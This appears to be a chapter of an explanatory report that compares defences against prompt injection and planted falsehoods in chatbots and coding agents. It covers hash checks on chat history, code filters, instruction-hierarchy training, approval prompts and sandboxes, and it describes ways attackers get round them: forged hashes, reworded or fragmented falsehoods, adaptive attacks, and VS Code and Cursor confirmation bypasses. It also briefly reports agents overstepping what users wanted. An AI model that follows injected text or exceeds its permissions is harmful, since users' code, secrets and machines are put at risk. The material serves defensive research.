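In November 2026, Giovanny and colleagues followed their experiment on planted falsehoods with a test of defences. It covered 3,249 sessions with three models from different families (Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-5.4 Mini). The main tests used the same 15-turn conversations as the earlier experiment. The researchers grouped attacks into layers by where the text enters the context and gave each layer its own check.

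| Where the text enters | Check | Result under attack | False alarms | What gets past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored history | Compare the history with a fingerprint saved after the last turn | Caught 126 of 126 changes on each of two models | 0 in 600 sessions | An attacker who also replaces the fingerprint |
| Supplied content | Compare each item's source and role with a trusted record | Caught 60 of 60 forged sources and 60 of 60 forged roles | 0 in 120 records | Hostile text from an approved source |
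| Instructions | Strip or refuse text that looks like an override | Model affirmed the falsehood in 0–1.2% of turns | 0 in 40 sessions for each version | The same falsehood in ordinary wording |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string calculated from the whole history. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the application can detect the change, discard the altered copy and restore the last clean one. The perfect score follows almost directly from how hashes work, so it is mainly evidence that the software worked.

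The hash check caught every change but made little difference to some answers. After a forged reply, GLM affirmed the falsehood in 2.5% of turns without the check and 2.7% with it. Forged replies rarely persuaded the model even without the check, so there was little to prevent. The check raised the median response time by 12–14%. Hashing takes microseconds, so something else probably caused most of the delay.

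Anyone can calculate a plain hash, so an attacker who changes the history can save a new hash to match. When the attacker did this, the hash check caught none of 20 attempts. A digital signature addresses this because producing a valid one requires a secret key, which the attacker presumably doesn't have.

The check on supplied content worked well against PoisonedRAG, a published set of hostile passages for document search. The model accepted the falsehood in seven of ten cases without defences and in none with all three checks. The passages failed because they had no source record. A company could require such a record for its own documents, but a chatbot that searches the web can't list every useful page in advance.

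Giovanny and colleagues also tested four older defences, such as putting markers around untrusted text or repeating the user's task after it. These flagged every overt instruction to accept a falsehood but only 10% of changed histories, and they raised false alarms in 35–50% of harmless sessions. They reacted to phrases like "peer-reviewed", which also turn up in ordinary conversation. Each false-alarm rate comes from only 20 sessions, so the true rates could be considerably higher or lower. A crude filter that refused anything resembling an override blocked about a third of turns in ordinary harmless sessions, and every turn in harmless sessions that used similar vocabulary.

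The two better instruction checks avoided these false alarms, but both depended on how the attack looked. Neither helped when the researchers reworded the falsehood as an accepted fact, with no brackets or commanding language. Gemini affirmed it in 48.6% of turns with no defence, and in 47.7% and 49.5% with the two checks. The test was exploratory, with 20 sessions per condition on one model. Still, a help page that recommends a malicious package resembles the reworded version much more than the overt one.

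Splitting a falsehood into harmless-looking fragments also worked, and none of the checks flagged any fragment. Gemini affirmed the falsehood in 19.5% of turns with three fragments and 34.1% with ten. An attacker could similarly spread a package recommendation over several pages, though this study tested false facts, not code.

### A valid signature on a hostile chat

A signature can show that a turn is the one the service stored, but not that it was harmless at the time. Giovanny and colleagues state this as a formal limit of their method, since the calculation uses the characters in the text whether or not the text is true.

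In the invoice chat described earlier, an attacker names a malicious package and a reader continues the conversation. The attacker really typed those messages and ChatGPT answered them, so every turn would match the stored copy and carry a valid signature. A "verified conversation" badge could even make the page more convincing.

Recording who wrote each turn would be more useful here than proving that the conversation had not been altered. The service could record that the early turns came from another account, show this to the reader and have the model treat them as quoted material. The model would then be less likely to treat the attacker's stated preference for a package as the reader's own. But colleagues who share a chat to pass on their preferences would have to state them again.

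### Cleaning code before the model reads it

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, describe a filter for code that a coding assistant retrieves. It picks out comments, text strings, names and blocks that are barely connected to the rest of the program, because these can influence a model while having little effect when the program runs. It examines them in three layers:

- A pattern check looks for known injection phrases, invisible characters and conspicuous blocks that the program doesn't use.
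- A likelihood check uses a small local model to find text that is statistically odd. The score for a token zᵢ is −log q(zᵢ | earlier text), which rises as the model finds the token less likely. CodeSentinel scores each comment or string separately, so that a long file can't dilute a short attack.
- An influence check replaces one suspicious piece with something neutral and measures how much the small model's prediction changes.

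The influence score for a piece n is

s(n) = JSD(π(X), π(X without n))

Here X is the full input, π is the small model's prediction, and JSD is a standard measure of how much two predictions differ, which is zero when they are identical. CodeSentinel removes or neutralises whatever it flags in the copy that the assistant reads, and does not change the project's files.

The detector's F1 score averaged 0.80 across six kinds of attack, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of hostile pieces a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The table shows attack success on three commercial models.

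| Model | Without CodeSentinel | With CodeSentinel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.1% | 8.3% |

About three in ten previously successful attacks still worked despite the filter. The filter also reduced performance on ordinary coding tasks. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the share solved on the first attempt fell by 6.23 percentage points. On RepoBench, which tests code completion in larger projects, exact matches fell by 32.67 points. The second drop probably overstates the harm, because a changed variable name can prevent an exact match without breaking the program.

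When attackers knew how the filter worked, its detection score fell from 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.74. The most effective trick was planting several copies of the same text, so that neutralising one changed little.

The six attacks didn't include plain-language to-do comments like those in Munir and colleagues' experiment. The influence check might catch them, but it might also flag honest to-do comments, which are meant to change what the model writes too. Bad example code could be even harder to catch, because the missing safety check is a flaw in the program's working logic, which CodeSentinel mostly leaves alone.

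### Training models to rank instructions

Training tries to stop the model from acting on hostile text that has already reached it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the approach to 2024, when researchers trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between three ranks of instruction. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact rule for this instruction hierarchy. Let B₀ be all possible answers and Cᵢ the answers that the instructions of role i allow. Working down from the highest role,

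Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer satisfies both
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model obeys a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with higher-ranked instructions. A planted package recommendation often doesn't conflict with any, so a model could follow this rule perfectly and still import the malicious package.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which another model kept generating new attacks to make it break a higher-ranked instruction. Its score on a fixed set of OpenAI's injection tests rose from 44% to 100%. They then paid 127 workers to attack the original and trained models, with bounties for success. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Adding a second check, in which the trained model reviewed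 its own answer for violations, reduced the attackers' success rate to 7.1%.

The training modestly reduced how often judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on typical ChatGPT requests, from 71% to 66%. The model did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. Its score for handling them correctly rose from 79% to 100% on tests similar to its training tasks and barely changed on a separate test, from 91% to 90%. When the researchers left out the training tasks that penalised needless refusals, the model refused considerably more.

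StruQ separates commands from data. The application places the trusted request and the untrusted text between reserved markers, and a filter deletes imitations of those markers from the untrusted text. Training then teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) explains that SecAlign adds training on pairs of good and bad answers, which teaches the model to prefer answers that ignore the injection. The paper also links such training to false refusals and worse results on harmless inputs.

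According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), known handwritten attacks almost never worked on StruQ, but a program that optimised the wording succeeded about 60% of the time. Nasr and colleagues beat StruQ in every case they tried, usually by imitating a system message. Their adaptive attacks also beat MetaSecAlign, SecAlign's successor.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with MetaSecAlign and proposes a new method, RETA, which trains a model to reason before each action about whether the action follows from the user's task. The table gives the paper's averages for Qwen3-4B, a small open model acting as an agent.

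| Defence | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | User's task completed under fixed attacks | User's task completed without attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PIGuard, a separate injection detector | 3.3% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON, which compares two runs of the agent | 3.9% | 20.8% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
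| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |

PIGuard looked excellent against fixed attacks but gave no protection against adaptive ones. It also interfered with the user's work, because a document it blocks may contain something the user needs. MetaSecAlign's 12.5% is far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached. However, the 12.5% is an average across six kinds of attack over 40 cases, while Nasr and colleagues put large resources into breaking the defence on a different model.

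RETA did best overall, but the trained model sometimes wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. It also sometimes rejected information that the user had told it to use. RETA's central question, whether a step follows from the user's request, may also be less useful against planted code, since importing a package does follow from a request to write a program.

All of this training relies on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* points out that a trained model gives more weight to whatever carries a high-ranking label. Better training could therefore make a hostile review more effective in the website chatbots that inserted customer reviews with system priority.

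### Catching harmful code in the answer

Checking the finished code can work wherever the attack came from, though the three screening methods Munir and colleagues tested together missed a quarter of the vulnerable programs. Hostile packages are easier to block, because a company can set its installers to refuse any package that isn't on an allowlist. An invented version of matplotlib would then fail to install even if a poisoned page had led the model to recommend it.

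A package allowlist must cover each package's download address and version as well as its name. In the Trail of Bits demonstration, the altered lock file kept the name of a real package but changed its download address. Someone also has to review new packages, so developers may have to wait for legitimate ones. An allowlist also doesn't stop insecure code that uses only approved packages.

### Confirmation steps in editors

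Coding agents can ask the user before they run a command or open a website. GitHub found several ways around these confirmations when it tested VS Code in 2025. One check for trusted websites compared text without working out the real domain, so the agent could send a secret access token to an attacker's site without asking. A built-in browser for testing local pages opened external pages too. The editor also saved the agent's changes to disk before the user had clicked "keep". In one test, a changed settings file took effect at once and opened the calculator, which stood in for malware.

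GitHub and the VS Code team fixed these problems. The editor now asks before an agent opens a new address, and agents can no longer edit files outside the project. But VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that not every permission mode is guaranteed to ask for approval for sensitive files. Users can also turn off prompts in every project with one setting, though VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* advises against this unless they understand the risk.

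An approval prompt can also fail to show what a command will do. Docker, which makes tools for isolating software, describes a flaw in Cursor that researchers disclosed in January 2026. Planted text could silently change settings on the developer's computer, so that an ordinary command ran the attacker's code once the developer approved it.

People tend to stop reading the approval prompts anyway. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of them. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers, they caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier behind auto mode caught 89%.

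Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is large enough that the classifier looks like a real improvement over manual approval. According to Anthropic figures relayed by Backslash Security, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of legitimate actions but missed 17% of those in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. That test mostly covered overeager agents, so the miss rate for planted instructions could be different.

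A sandbox, which confines the agent to an isolated part of the computer, limits the damage when a prompt or classifier fails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. VS Code's restricted mode is stricter. It disables the Copilot chat, so a developer can use it to look at a stranger's project but not to work on it with an assistant. Neither protects a developer who later copies the finished program out and runs it normally.

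### Checks before running a command

Trend Micro advises people to go straight to a product's official website, to distrust installation steps that involve pasting a command, and to use package managers such as npm or Homebrew. Following this advice would have prevented many of the infections described earlier. But new users who follow Homebrew's own instructions install it by pasting a command, and a package manager can install a malicious package as easily as a good one.

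| Check | What it can catch | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find the official instructions without clicking an ad, and compare the commands | A fake installation guide | Tasks such as freeing disk space may have no single official command |
| Paste the command into a text editor first | A copy button that copies something other than what the page shows | The user may not understand the command |
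| Look for unreadable strings or an instruction to download and run a script | Most of the shared-chat lures | Some genuine installers also download and run scripts |
| Ask a chatbot about the command in a new conversation | Familiar tricks, as with the fake Atlas guide | The chatbot may see the script's address but not its contents |
| Look up a package's publisher and age | A recent imitation | An attacker may have taken over an established package |
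| Stop if a script unexpectedly asks for the computer's password | An attempt to gain full control | The script is already running and may have taken files |

These checks suit commands, packages and downloads, but they don't help much with working code that contains a security weakness. To find the weakness, the user would have to ask what happens when a stranger enters something unexpected, which takes some knowledge of security. A second chatbot can help with that review, but it should get the code without the original comments, since they may falsely say the code is safe.
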